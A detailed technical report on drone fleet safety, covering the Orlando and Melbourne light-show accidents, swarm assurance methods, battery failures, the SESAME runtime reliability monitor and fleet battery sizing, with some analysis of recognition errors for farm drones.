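Even the failure of a single drone can defeat a safety zone. The AAIB reports that in a British case, one drone of the same Uvify model left a formation of 540 drones and climbed to 196 m. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted its height estimate, so it added thrust to correct a descent that was not happening. Its motors cut out automatically once it was outside the geofence, and it fell into a hedge 50 m beyond the area the operator had cleared of people.

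### Why the status display was green

The NTSB does not list what the display tested. A green status on such a system usually means that the drone has a radio link, a satellite fix, a charged battery and a show loaded. A drone can meet all of these conditions and still have the wrong flight path. The display evidently did not compare the show's programmed centre with where the drones were standing.

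A read-back check would catch a file that never arrived. The laptop calculates a short code, called a checksum, from the file it meant to send, and each drone does the same with the file it holds. If any drone's code is missing or doesn't match the laptop's, the fleet cannot launch. This check would not have caught the wrong centre point, because the codes would still match if the laptop's own file contained the error.

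The check can catch a wrong number only if it uses information from outside the show plan. The drones can supply this by reporting their own positions before take-off, which are accurate to centimetres with a correction signal from a receiver on the ground. Software could average all 500 positions and compare the result with the programmed centre, where a 5 m gap would be obvious. It could also check the programmed heading against the rows of the grid, since a 7° error puts the end of a 20 m row about 2.4 m out of line.

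The geofence buffer is harder to check because nothing on the site conflicts with a value of 5 m. The laptop would have to look up the current value in a central record and block the launch if its own value was out of date.

The timing of checks also matters, because a check is only valid until the next change. The crew restarted the whole fleet minutes before the show and had little time to repeat any checks afterwards.

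Sky Elements told FOX 35 Orlando that the accident was isolated and involved actions outside its established procedures. That is hard to reconcile with the final report, in which investigators found that the company had no formal process for a second person to verify critical settings. The company now requires two licensed pilots at each show to confirm the pre-flight steps independently. A second pilot who measured the grid against the site plan could have caught the errors in both the centre and the heading, but one who only reads the same laptop screen will probably miss such errors.

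A small test flight is another option. The night before a show at Docklands in Melbourne in July 2023, the crew flew ten drones and found that the programmed launch location was wrong. They corrected it, but the show failed for a different reason.

### Docklands: wind as the shared cause

On 14 July 2023, 427 of 500 drones ended up in Melbourne's Victoria Harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), traces the loss to wind. Each drone weighed 725 g and had a wind limit of 8 m/s. The ground station displayed a wind speed of 9.9 m/s about 20 seconds after the launch command, and 18.5 m/s once the drones were moving out over the water. Nobody was hurt, and divers recovered 236 of the drones.

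The drones had the same limit and faced the same wind, so they failed together. At one point, 397 of them reported being out of position. Their motors could not hold them in place even at full power. No inspection of individual drones would have prevented this, and spare drones of the same model would also have gone into the harbour.

The crew had several chances to detect the high wind. Thirteen minutes before launch, they measured 7 m/s at ground level, and the pilot said it was probably windier higher up. The company's wind plan allowed them to send up a single drone to test the wind, but the plan was an attachment to the event paperwork and the checklists did not mention it. The ground station software showed a wind reading in the corner of the screen, but neither pilot knew about it, and it gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit.

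They were also short of time. A boat's mast stood in the drones' path, and the pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes learning how to move the show around it, which takes someone who knows the software about five minutes. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes. The copilot, who outranked the pilot as the company's chief remote pilot, thought conditions were good enough. When the copilot read out the last checklist item, on the pilot's confidence, the pilot answered "terrified". The pilot may have been joking, but the checklist did not require the crew to stop for any answer, and they launched.

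The safety zone was also too small for the wind. A show at the maximum permitted height needed 70 m between the geofence and the public, but the ATSB estimates that the crew left 47 to 54 m. At twice the wind limit, the company's method would have required more than 100 m. Like the fence in Orlando, the safety zone relied on an assumption that had already failed, in this case that the wind was within the limit.

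At a later show, at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026, 89 drones crashed into the water and the ground. A witness in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* describes drones coming down within metres of people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau is investigating and has not yet given a cause.

### Stopping a fleet in mid-air

The Docklands drones flew as little as 1.5 m apart and had no sensors to detect each other. Only accurate positions and timing kept them from colliding, and a stop command disrupts the timing. The pilot had these choices:

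| Command | What each drone does | Difficulty with a whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter | Holds its position | Uses up the battery, and fails if the wind is too strong |
| Return to launch | Flies back to its starting point | Routes cross, so collisions are likely |
| Land | Descends where it is | Comes down on whatever is below |
| Motor cut | Falls | Hits whatever is below, at speed |

The Docklands pilot chose to command the drones to loiter. The first command failed because the pilot had not selected any drones. The second, five seconds later, reached every drone that was still connected, but they could not hold position and sank. Meanwhile, the copilot took control of one runaway drone and switched off its motors. By then, more than 400 others were showing errors, and the ground station soon lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds.

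In Orlando, the pilot decided not to stop the show, citing the number of steps needed to pause it, the difficulty of recovering drones already in the air, and their flight paths. That was reasonable if the surviving drones' routes no longer crossed, and they did finish without another collision. However, he had presumably not realised that the show was 18 m too close to the crowd. Continuing kept hundreds of drones nearer to people than planned, and a single failure like the British one could have hurt someone else.

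Stopping earlier, while the drones were still above their launch grid, would have been better. Both fleets were already showing signs of trouble. In Orlando the layers were uneven. At Docklands, 123 drones reported errors within 45 seconds of the first take-off, and six seconds before the fleet moved off, the pilot warned people nearby that drones might fall on them. The move was automatic, and nobody had to approve it.

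Software could reverse this by holding the fleet over the grid until nearly all the drones were in position and the pilot had confirmed. If they weren't, the drones could land directly below, on ground the crew had already cleared. The Docklands operator has since added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. The ATSB also recommended an active wind alarm to the manufacturer, which replied that this was technically possible but did not commit to it.

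### AERoS: assuring how a group behaves

Most safety standards for robots deal with one machine at a time. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for swarms, meaning groups of robots that coordinate among themselves. Their concern is emergent behaviour, which nobody programs directly and which arises when robots react to one another and their surroundings. A traffic jam is an everyday example. They adapted the process from AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on the safety of machine learning, and it has six stages:

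1. **Scoping.** The team describes the swarm and its surroundings, and lists hazards for the group as a whole. It traces how a fault in one robot can spread to its neighbours and then to the whole swarm.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these hazards into measurable limits for normal running, for running with faults, and for the worst case.
3. **Data.** It decides what information each robot will have, and in which conditions and with which faults to test the swarm.
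4. **Behaviour design.** It writes rules for individual robots that should produce the intended group behaviour.
5. **Verification.** It tests the result against the requirements, with simulations, physical trials or mathematical models.
6. **Deployment.** It tries out the real swarm in realistic settings, with a way to shut down all the robots in an emergency, and records where reality may differ from the tests.

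Each stage also produces part of a written argument, and together these parts form the safety case.

The paper's example is a cloakroom where small wheeled robots fetch and store jackets. In normal operation, the swarm must have less than one collision a day at more than 0.5 m/s. Such collisions may increase by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose all communication, or when half of them lose half their wheel motors. Robots must slow to below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a guest. One trained person should monitor between 5 and 20 robots, whereas one pilot at Orlando was responsible for 498 drones.

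A light show is not really a swarm in this sense, because each drone follows its own timed route and does not react to the others. The process can still be applied to the Orlando errors:

| Problem at Orlando | Would AERoS have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Drones with wrong flight paths cross during take-off | Probably, if the team had listed bad launch data as a hazard and simulated it |
| A new show centre reaches only 498 of 500 drones | Probably, because the process calls for tests with faults in part of the swarm |
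| Pausing the show takes too many steps | Yes, if the team had rehearsed an emergency shutdown in the air |
| Someone enters the wrong centre and heading on site | Only if a requirement covered settings entered on the day |
| A laptop has an outdated geofence buffer | Unlikely, because the setting changed after any such assessment |
| No second person verifies the settings | Unlikely, because the example requirements do not cover how staff set up the robots |

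AERoS is strongest on design and weakest on the crew's work in the last half-hour before launch, when the Orlando errors occurred. Its example requirements also assume that faults affect a tenth or a half of the robots. An assessor would have to add the case where every robot has the same wrong setting.

There is little evidence yet on how well the process works. Abeywickrama and colleagues checked nearly all the cloakroom requirements in a simulated 4 m by 4 m laboratory, and they list a worked example of the full process as future work. A follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), takes its requirements from AERoS and verifies swarm behaviour with mathematical models based on simulation data. Neither example deals with the problem that a drone cannot stop where it is and switch off, as a cloakroom robot can.

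### What carries over to farm fleets

Shared settings are just as dangerous on a farm. Many spray drones rely on position corrections that a base station on the ground broadcasts to the whole fleet. If someone enters the base station's position 5 m wrong, every drone flies 5 m to one side. The geofence and the mapped power lines are off by the same amount, so the screen looks normal. This error would use up more than half of the 8 m that a sprayer needs to stop short of a wire (see the previous section). The crew can check for it in a minute by placing one drone on a surveyed mark, such as a gatepost, and comparing the coordinates.

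The same arithmetic applies to small fleets. If each of three drones has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion flights. With a beta factor of 1 per cent, they will fail together once in 100,000 flights, which is 10,000 times as often.

AERoS may suit some farm fleets better than it suits light shows. In Temesgen and colleagues' scouting fleet, drones hand unfinished routes to their neighbours. A strong headwind could leave every drone short of charge at once, with none able to take over another's route, and testing one drone alone would not reveal this problem.

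Farm fleets are less dense than drone shows. Three sprayers in a large field can stay tens of metres apart or fly at different heights, so one drone on a wrong route seldom hits another. The exception is the refill point, where the drones come close to each other and to the crew. Farm drones can also land where they are, usually on crops. If they all wait in the air for instructions instead, they may run low on battery at the same time.

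A farm also has no crowd, so far fewer people are exposed, but each drone is much heavier. Ignoring air resistance, a 1 kg show drone has to fall about 30 m to reach EASA's 290-joule limit, while a 50 kg sprayer reaches it after falling 60 cm. All 498 drones that took off in Orlando weighed about 490 kg together, less than six XAG P100 Pros at their maximum weight.

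## Battery failure in flight: the SESAME trials with three drones

The drones in a fleet usually carry the same model of battery and drain it at about the same pace, so a battery problem can affect the whole fleet, as a wrong setting did in Orlando. SESAME, a research project that the European Union funded from 2021 to 2023, built software that estimates during flight how likely each drone is to fail. Its engineers tested the software on a search fleet of three drones. One of them kept flying after its battery suddenly lost half its charge.

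### How a battery fails in the air

A lithium battery's voltage drops whenever the motors draw current, by an amount equal to the current times the cells' resistance. Sharma and Atkins measured a resistance of about 6 milliohms in a cell of a standard small-drone battery. At 50 amps, that lowers the cell's voltage by 0.3 V, so a roughly half-full cell that rests at 3.8 V delivers 3.5 V. In their model, a worn cell has twice the resistance, so it would deliver 3.2 V. The motor electronics shut down at about 3.3 V, so this drone would fall with about half its charge unused.

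Cold has a similar effect. Below 10°C the model increases the resistance by half, which leaves even the good cell at 3.35 V. Age also reduces how much charge a battery can hold. Sharma and Atkins treat a 20 per cent loss as the end of a battery's service life, and their software judges a battery by its worst cell because cells age unevenly.

Other failures are sudden. A short circuit inside a cell can heat it enough to start chemical reactions that release more heat, and the battery may catch fire. Sharma and Atkins therefore assume a drone with two batteries in parallel and software that switches between them. The second battery adds weight, so the motors draw more current throughout every flight, even though such failures are rare.

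A healthy battery can also come loose. CHIRP, a British programme for reporting aviation incidents, describes a drone that hit a roof after its battery probably disconnected in flight. The charge was 77 per cent and there had been no battery warning. The latch may have been worn, or the crew may not have closed it fully.

Sprayers put an unusual load on their batteries. A grower who sprays vines with a 30-litre drone told International Wine Challenge that a battery lasts 15 to 20 minutes, usually enough for two full tanks. The power a drone needs to hover rises roughly with its weight raised to an exponent of 1.5, so a 45 kg drone carrying 30 kg of liquid needs about twice as much power as it does with an empty tank. When the drone takes off with its second tank, its motors draw their highest current from a half-empty battery while the crew is standing nearby.

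### Why a percentage is a poor safety measure

On 4 September 2018 an emergency-services drone fell 20 m onto a road at Tilbury Docks in England while its batteries showed 77 per cent charge. The crew had closed off the area, and nobody was hurt. According to AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210* (2019), the drone carried two new batteries that the crew believed were full. The charge reading went wrong in four steps, shown here with illustrative percentages:

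1. A battery has no gauge that measures charge directly. A chip inside it adds up the current that flows in and out.
2. During long storage, a tiny stray voltage made the chip record a current that did not exist, so the reading crept upwards. A battery that really held 20 per cent might show 95.
3. The charger stopped when the reading reached 100, after adding only 5 points. The battery now held 25 per cent.
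4. In flight the reading counted down from 100, and the battery was empty when it still showed about 75.

The Tilbury drone used 23 points of charge before it fell, so it had probably taken off about a quarter full.

The chip's software included a correction for stray currents, but the battery supplier's default setting turned it off. The drone's maker, DJI, knew this and did not change the setting because it expected the currents to be small. DJI released an update in August 2018 to turn the correction on. The Tilbury batteries had that update, but it did not work on every battery.

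Both of the drone's batteries had the same fault, so the second one gave no protection. The same fault brought down three other drones in Britain that year. Over Piccadilly Gardens in Manchester, a drone began an automatic landing from about 80 m while its controller showed 12 minutes and 9 seconds of flying time left. It lost all power less than 2.5 seconds later (AAIB, 2019). At Ledbury, another drone's motors stopped at a height of 4 m when the battery reading was 75 per cent (AAIB, 2019).

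Voltage is harder to fake, but it gives a late warning because it does not fall steadily as the battery empties. At Tilbury the drone detected low voltage nine seconds before the end of the flight and began to land three seconds later. Voltage is more useful before take-off. The Tilbury batteries measured 22.5 V, while a full pair would have shown 26.3 V, so a rule that rejected any battery that read as full but had a low voltage would have kept the drone on the ground.

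DJI later added a second estimate of charge, which the flight controller calculates independently. If the two estimates differ by more than 10 per cent at certain points, the drone returns or lands. Meanwhile, the UK Civil Aviation Authority suspended permissions that relied on an "Operational Safety Case" for this series of drones (CAA, *SN-2018/008*, 2018). Those safety cases had assumed that the drones would not lose power.

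AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) reports that a pilot in a later accident recommended checking at the start of each flight, before climbing away, that both batteries drain at the same rate. This would help to catch one bad battery, but it might well miss two that are wrong by the same amount, as at Tilbury.

### SafeDrones: from sensor readings to a probability

SESAME's runtime monitor, SafeDrones, combines readings from several parts of the drone into one estimate. The paper *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) describes how the monitor works.

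The analysis starts with a fault tree, a diagram that traces one unwanted event, here the loss of the drone, down to the failures that could cause it. The simple version has three branches, for the battery, the motors and the onboard processor, while a fuller version has nine categories of failure and 28 basic events. Suppose the three failures in the simple version occur independently, with probabilities of 5, 2 and 1 per cent, and any one of them is enough to lose the drone. The drone's chance of surviving is then 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 92 per cent, so its probability of failure is about 8 per cent.

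SafeDrones uses a fault tree in which each branch ends in a small model instead of the usual fixed probability. It updates these models from sensor readings during the flight. In the tests, it read the battery level and processor temperature every second.

SafeDrones represents the battery with a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states and assumes that the chance of moving from one to another depends only on the present state. The battery model has four charge levels, each covering 25 percentage points, and a failed state.

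In a simplified example, a battery has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one level each minute, and reaching the lowest level counts as failure. A battery at the top level must drop three times to fail, which takes 30 minutes on average and has a 7 per cent chance of happening within 10 minutes. If a sensor shows 40 per cent charge, the software restarts the calculation from the third level, one drop from failure. The average time to failure falls to 10 minutes, and the chance of failure within 10 minutes rises to 65 per cent.

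The real model adds ageing, separate rates for use and inactivity, and waiting times that need not follow a constant chance per minute. The coarse charge levels still produce odd results. Aslansefat and colleagues note that the estimate jumps when the charge falls below 75 per cent, but a fall from 74 to 51 per cent leaves the battery at the same level.

The battery model comes from a 2010 paper by Kim, Ghosh and Trivedi on sensor networks, whose devices typically draw far less current than a drone and spend long periods idle. In SafeDrones' current documentation, *Battery, processor, GPS, and collision models* lists the charge percentage as an input but not the battery's voltage or temperature. SafeDrones would therefore fail to detect a worn cell whose voltage collapses under load. At Tilbury, it would have put the battery in its top level, based on a charge reading of 77 per cent, nine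 seconds before the motors stopped.

The developers acknowledge this dependence. Aslansefat and colleagues assume perfect monitoring and leave false readings to future work. SafeDrones is meant to run alongside a separate fault-detection system, and its developers warn in the documentation that the models do not replace the sensors.

The result of the motor branch depends on which motors have failed as well as how many. A four-rotor drone such as the XAG P100 Pro normally loses control when one motor stops. A six-rotor drone may stay controllable, depending on where the failed motor sits and which way the neighbouring motors spin. SafeDrones' *Propulsion-system reliability* warns that listing the motors in the wrong order can change the result. If a technician wired or numbered the motors in a different order from the model's, the estimate could be wrong even if every sensor worked.

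### The effect of an overheated processor

For the processor, SafeDrones uses the Arrhenius equation, which chemists developed to describe how heat speeds up reactions. Engineers use it to estimate how much faster electronics age when they run hot:

**AF = exp[(Ea / k) × (1/Tr − 1/Ta)]**

AF is the factor by which ageing speeds up. Ea is the activation energy, the energy barrier of the ageing process, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Tr is the reference temperature and Ta the actual one, both in kelvins.

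The paper uses an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts, a reference temperature of 29°C and a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours at that temperature. For a processor at 80°C, the calculation runs as follows:

- Ea / k = 0.3 / 0.00008617 = about 3,481
- 1/Tr − 1/Ta = 1/302.15 − 1/353.15 = about 0.000478
- AF = exp(3,481 × 0.000478) = about 5.3
- Mean time to failure = 1,000 / 5.3 = about 189 hours

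The paper's table of input values swaps the labels of two constants, listing Ea as the Boltzmann constant and k as the activation energy. Anyone who copied the values by symbol would get a factor of almost exactly 1, and the processor would appear as reliable at 80°C as at 29°C. Leaving the temperatures in degrees Celsius would have the opposite effect, giving a factor with 34 digits, and the software would report that the processor is about to fail.

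Even the correct factor matters little on a single flight, raising the chance of failure over 10 minutes from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 1,100. But the equation describes only gradual ageing, and a processor can also slow down or switch off as soon as it gets too hot.

In the simple fault tree, temperature affects only the processor. In hot weather on a farm, heat also reaches the battery and the motors, so the tree can make the drone look safer than it is.

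### ConSerts: from a probability to a decision

SESAME used ConSerts, short for Conditional Safety Certificates, to decide what a drone should do based on the probability. These are rules that engineers write and check before the flight. Each rule guarantees a certain level of performance as long as certain conditions hold. If a condition fails, the software moves to the next rule down, and the last rule has no conditions.

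Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Partner Project*, describe the rules for a search fleet. They grade each drone's reliability as high, medium or low, using the SafeDrones estimate. They also grade its navigation. The best grade promises a position accurate to within 0.5 m. If satellite positioning fails, other drones can help locate it to within 0.75 m, and the remaining methods promise 1 m. The two grades together determine what the drone does, and a second set of rules combines the results for the fleet:

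| Decision for | Possible results |
|---|---|
| One drone | Continue and accept extra work; continue its own work only; hold position; return to base or land; make an emergency landing |
| The fleet | Complete the mission as planned; share a lost drone's work among the others; complete only part of the mission |

An assessor can check these rules one at a time, which is easier than testing every flight the fleet might make. But the rules are reliable only if their inputs are accurate and the fallbacks are in the right order. "Hold position" is sensible when a radio link drops for a moment, but a drone with a failing battery would use up the charge it needs to land. An emergency landing is a reasonable last resort over an empty field, but over the refill point it could bring the drone down on the crew.

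Sharing out the work of a drone that drops out also depends on how much charge the others have. Suppose each of three drones has 30 per cent left, keeps 10 per cent in reserve and needs 15 per cent to finish its route, leaving 5 percentage points to spare. If one drops out, the other two can cover at most 10 of the 15 points of work it leaves behind, and less once they have used charge to fly there.

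### The battery trial

The SESAME fleet consisted of three DJI Matrice 300 RTK drones, each with an added computer to process its camera images. The project used both simulations and real flights. In the battery test, one drone's charge dropped from 80 to 40 per cent at 250 seconds, which Nikolaou and colleagues attribute to high temperature. They compared two responses:

- **Without SESAME's software**, the drone stopped work at once and returned to base for a new battery, which they estimated would take 60 seconds.
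- **With the software**, the drone continued until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9. It finished its mission at about 510 seconds, the same moment at which the estimate would have triggered an emergency landing.

They report availability of about 91 per cent with the software and 80 per cent without it, but don't give the formula. They probably used something similar to flying time divided by the total of flying time and the 60-second battery change, which gives 89 per cent for a 510-second flight and 81 per cent for a 250-second one. A drone scores worse on this kind of measure if it lands early, even if landing was the safe choice.

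The benefit was also small. A drone that changed its battery and resumed its task would have finished roughly a minute later, plus the time to fly to the battery change and back. To save that time, the other drone flew for more than four minutes on a battery that had just lost half its charge.

The success depended on when the mission ended. In 2022, Aslansefat and colleagues had used the same fault, which they describe as simulated, with the same drop at the same second. Their mission, an inspection of power-line poles, took 750 seconds without faults. In that version, the processor also overheated at 400 seconds. The estimate passed 0.9 at 500 seconds, and the drone would have had to make an emergency landing with its work unfinished. In the 2025 test, Nikolaou and colleagues assumed that the mission would be complete at about 510 seconds.

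The comparison also favours the software because the drone without it follows an unusually cautious rule. A common alternative, which the AAIB describes for DJI's older Matrice 210, is for the drone to go home when its charge falls to a preset level and to land if it has too little to get back. A drone with 40 per cent left might well have continued under that rule too.

Continuing was probably also the wrong response. After the crashes in 2018, DJI programmed its drones to return or land when two estimates of charge differed by more than 10 per cent. An unexplained 40-point drop is a much stronger sign of a fault in the battery or its gauge, and until someone has examined them, nobody knows whether the battery really holds the remaining 40 per cent.

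The trial measured how much time a drone spent working and did not count crashes, near misses or people at risk. It also involved a single scripted fault, so it can't show how often the software would miss a real one. The monitor described in the first section had to catch 999 of every 1,000 failures. Engineers would need about 3,000 failures of varied kinds without a miss to support such a figure with 95 per cent confidence.

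### What a threshold of 0.9 means

Aslansefat and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.9. They say that the threshold can vary with the mission and the time a drone needs to land safely, and that a team of safety experts should set it. The SafeDrones documentation likewise leaves thresholds and safety policy to whoever builds the software into a larger system. This is reasonable, since the developers can't know what lies under every flight. However, neither paper derives 0.9 from the risk to people on the ground.

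Taken literally, the 90 per cent figure is far too high. With that chance of falling, a drone less than 1 m across, flying over farmland with 5 people per km², would strike about 3 people per 100,000 flights. If every strike were fatal, that would be roughly 200 times the JARUS benchmark for a 510-second flight. To meet the benchmark, the drone would have to land when its probability of failure reached about 0.4 per cent.

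The 0.9 is probably not a literal probability, though. Aslansefat and colleagues write that they assumed a mission of about 800 hours for the fault-free case, although the flight took 750 seconds. With a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours, the processor has a 0.02 per cent chance of failing in 750 seconds and a 53 per cent chance in 750 hours. The estimates could climb so high in one short flight if the calculation counted each second as an hour. The 0.9 would then be a warning score, which an assessor could not use in the harm-per-hour formula.

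The estimate may have crossed the threshold simply because the battery charge fell to 25 per cent. The current SafeDrones code reports certain failure at or below that level. If the trial used the same rule, the charge had to fall only 15 percentage points in the 260 seconds after the fault, slightly slower than it had been falling before. An instruction to land at 25 per cent would then have had the same effect as the calculation.

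Sharma and Atkins use a different test that is easier to connect to a safe landing. Their software compares the time until the battery is empty with the flying time still needed plus a safety margin. It also raises a warning when any cell drops below 3.4 V, just above the shutdown voltage. A drone 50 m up that descends at 3 m/s needs about 17 seconds to land, so the operator can set a margin in seconds and test it.

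An average time to failure is not a safe substitute for that margin, because many batteries fail well before the average. If failures come at random with an average of 10 minutes, a landing that takes one minute still has about a 10 per cent chance of ending in a crash. (The legal energy reserve for US spray drones comes up with the Hylio exemption.)

### False messages and the vineyard

SESAME also tested how the fleet would respond to spoofing, in which an attacker sends false data that looks genuine. The false messages pulled one drone off its mapping route. Software that watches the network traffic for known patterns of attack detected them "immediately", according to Nikolaou and colleagues, and ConSerts switched the drone to a backup method of navigation. A nearby drone used its camera to estimate where the affected drone was and guided it to a safe landing without satellite positioning.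 The authors give no detection time in seconds, landing error or rate of false alarms. An attack that is not on the list of known patterns could go unnoticed. On a large farm, the nearest drone might also be too far away for its camera to help. (The project's person-detection test and its SafeML tool concern recognition errors, the subject of the next section.)

The closest SESAME came to spraying was a set of preliminary tests at a vineyard in Luxembourg, which researchers from the University of Luxembourg ran with the winemaker Domaine Kox in 2021. *The Era of Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, an article from SnT, the university's security and reliability centre, describes the aim as 30 per cent less fungicide and up to 60 per cent more effective spraying than with a tractor. The researchers also planned drone routes to maximise safety in wind. Holger Voos, one of the project's leaders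 at the university, said the hardest part was guaranteeing the behaviour of autonomous robots "because you cannot test all of the possibilities".

The project's public summaries give no safety results from the vineyard. The final report to the EU, CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, describes "significant improvements" for robotics engineers across several industries, but gives no failure rates or counts of people or obstacles detected. The deliverables listed on CORDIS include a method and criteria for evaluating each use. The battery result comes from a camera drone in a search mission, so it is weak evidence for a sprayer, whose weight changes with every tank.

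### When all the batteries run down together

Route-planning software usually gives each drone about the same amount of work, because that finishes the job soonest. Ramesh and Thomas (2026) point out in *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* that drones that take off together with equal workloads also run low on battery together, so they all need replacing within a few minutes. A fleet with enough spares on average can still run out at that moment.

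Their rule for the number of spares is:

**k = m(⌈R⌉ + 1)**

Here m is the number of drones working at once, k is the number of spares, and R is the time a drone spends out of action divided by the time it can work. The brackets mean that R is rounded up to a whole number. The whole fleet has m + k drones.

Take a farm with three working drones, each of which flies for 15 minutes and then needs 36 minutes to return, recharge and get ready. R is 2.4, which rounds up to 3, so k is 3 × 4 = 12 spares and the fleet has 15 drones. The timetable shows where the number comes from:

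1. Three drones take off at minute 0.
2. Three spares replace them at minute 15, three more at minute 30 and another three at minute 45.
3. The first group is ready again at minute 51, in time for the next change at minute 60.

Nine spares are therefore enough if everything runs on time, and the other three cover delays. With R = 2.4 the schedule already has nine minutes of slack, but if recharging took 44 minutes instead of 36, the first group would be ready only a minute before its next take-off.

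Few farmers would buy 12 spare drones, and they rarely need to, because a crew can swap the battery. If a swap takes three minutes, R is 0.2. Ramesh and Thomas show that one spare per working drone is enough when R is below 1, so three working drones need a fleet of 6 instead of 15. Spraying can usually be done with fewer, because Ramesh and Thomas count any gap in the work as a failure, whereas a farmer can usually let a drone sit on the ground for three minutes.

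The rule is more useful to a farmer for working out how many batteries are needed. If each battery powers a drone for 15 minutes and is then out of use for 36, the same reasoning gives 12 spares besides the three in the air.

Ramesh and Thomas tested the rule in simulations with 1,000 missions for each of five cases. The hardest had ten working drones and an R of 3.39. They compared their rule with a formula from telephone engineering, which treats requests for a spare as independent, like phone calls:

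| Method | Spares | Missions without a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| m × ⌈R⌉, with no buffer | 40 | 0.2% |
| Telephone formula, 1% chance of refusal per request | 46 | 69.9% |
| Ramesh and Thomas | 50 | 99.8% |

With the telephone formula, 95 per cent of the shortages came in the busiest tenth of five-minute periods, which supports their explanation that bunching was to blame. Part of the problem is also simple arithmetic. A mission in this case needs about 52 replacements, and if each has a 99 per cent chance of success, all of them succeed only 59 per cent of the time. (The paper gives about 44 per cent, which does not match its own formula.)

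The proof behind the rule shows that no shortages occur if drones return exactly on schedule. In the simulations, wind and uneven routes sometimes put about 45 drones out of action at once, more than the theoretical maximum of 40. The buffer of ten covered most of these cases.

Small fleets did well with fewer spare batteries than the rule requires. With four working drones and an R of 2.15, 12 spares were enough in all 1,000 missions, compared with the required 16. A farmer with three drones could probably manage with nine instead of 12, as long as delays stay short.

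Chargers may be a tighter limit. Ramesh and Thomas assume there are always enough, but three drones that each empty a battery every 15 minutes use 12 batteries an hour. A charger that takes 30 minutes per battery can fill two an hour, so the crew needs six chargers to keep up. With only two, the stock of charged batteries shrinks by eight an hour, and extra spares only delay when it runs out. Lins, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Drone Surveillance System Availability and Reliability*, also found battery performance critical. In their model, a 30-hour surveillance mission needed 15 to 20 spare batteries and a charging time below 36 minutes to be more than 80 per cent reliable.

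While the drones are on the ground, a shortage of batteries only delays the work. The danger is greater when several drones return at once with little charge. If there is one landing spot and each battery change takes two minutes, the third drone has to hover for four minutes, which is more than a quarter of the flight time of a 15-minute battery. The 10 per cent reserve in the scouting fleet's planning rule would cover only a minute and a half of that wait.

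The crew can avoid the queue by launching the drones five minutes apart. Staggering also reduces the number of spares needed, and Ramesh and Thomas show that perfect staggering makes the extra buffer unnecessary. If the drones have to take off together, the software can give them first routes of 5, 10 and 15 minutes and equal routes after that.

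## Misidentified targets: people, animals and weeds seen from the air

SESAME's engineers also tested how well their three drones could find people. A drone can fail at this while its battery, motors and route are all in order. Recognition software sorts what a camera sees into categories such as crop, weed, animal and person. A false negative occurs when the software misses a target that is there, and a false positive when it reports a target that isn't. The cost of each depends on what the drone does with the answer:

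| Use | Cost of a false negative | Cost of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping a field for someone to check later | Nobody looks at that spot | A few seconds of checking |
| Choosing what to spray | A weed survives and sets seed | Wasted herbicide, or a damaged crop plant |
| Stopping for a person or animal | An injury or a death | A needless stop |

Most recognition software gives each object a confidence score and reports the objects that score above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer targets but produces more false alarms, so the developer has to choose which error to tolerate. A threshold that works well for mapping can be useless on a drone that brakes at every alarm, because false alarms would stop it too often.

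### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a drone photographs a meadow and its software cuts the pictures into 10,000 tiles, of which 10 contain an animal. The software finds 95 per cent of the animals and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the empty tiles. The average result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal in the tile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Empty tile | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

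If 10 of 10,000 image tiles contain an animal, software that misses one animal in twenty and wrongly flags 1 per cent of empty tiles will raise about 109 alarms on average. About 91 per cent of those alarms will be false, because there are 999 empty tiles for every tile with an animal.

In a pasture where a herd fills 1,000 of the tiles, the same software would raise 950 true alarms and 90 false ones, so 91 per cent of its alarms would be real. A supplier who tests on pictures full of animals can therefore report a much higher share of real alarms than a farmer with a nearly empty field will get.

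Someone checking the alarms at a desk, at five seconds each, would finish the meadow in nine minutes. A sprayer that stopped for ten seconds at each alarm would hover for 18 minutes, longer than many spray-drone batteries last. The crew would soon raise the threshold or switch the function off. A stricter setting might raise false alarms on only 0.1 per cent of the empty tiles, leaving 18 alarms, but miss one animal in five.

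Overall accuracy, the share of all tiles that the software gets right, does not show these differences. In the meadow it is 99.0 per cent, but software that never raised an alarm would score 99.9 per cent and miss every animal.

Misses on two passes over the same meadow usually aren't independent, because an animal hidden by tall grass on the first pass is still hidden on the second. A second pass therefore cuts the miss rate from 5 per cent by less than independence would predict, which is to 0.25 per cent. Sending another drone from the fleet doesn't help much either if it runs the same software, trained on the same pictures, because it has the same blind spots. This is a common-cause failure, like the shared settings in Orlando.

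### How SESAME checked its person detector

SESAME's drones detected people with tiny YOLOv4, a neural network small enough to run on their onboard computers. The network learned from labelled images, and it can give high-confidence answers about scenes unlike any in its training data. The project therefore added three tools that estimate how far to trust the network.

SafeML compares the images from the flight with the images used in training. *Keep your Distance* (2022) and Nikolaou and colleagues describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

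1. Before the flight, engineers choose a reference set of training images and describe each one by numbers, such as its brightness.
2. During the flight, the software collects the latest camera images in a sliding window, dropping the oldest as new ones arrive.
3. For each number, it works out what share of the images falls at or below every possible value. This curve is the empirical cumulative distribution function.
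4. It measures the distance between the curve for the window and the curve for the reference set.
5. It draws repeated random samples from the data to check that the distance is larger than chance would produce.
6. It compares the distance with a threshold that the user has set.

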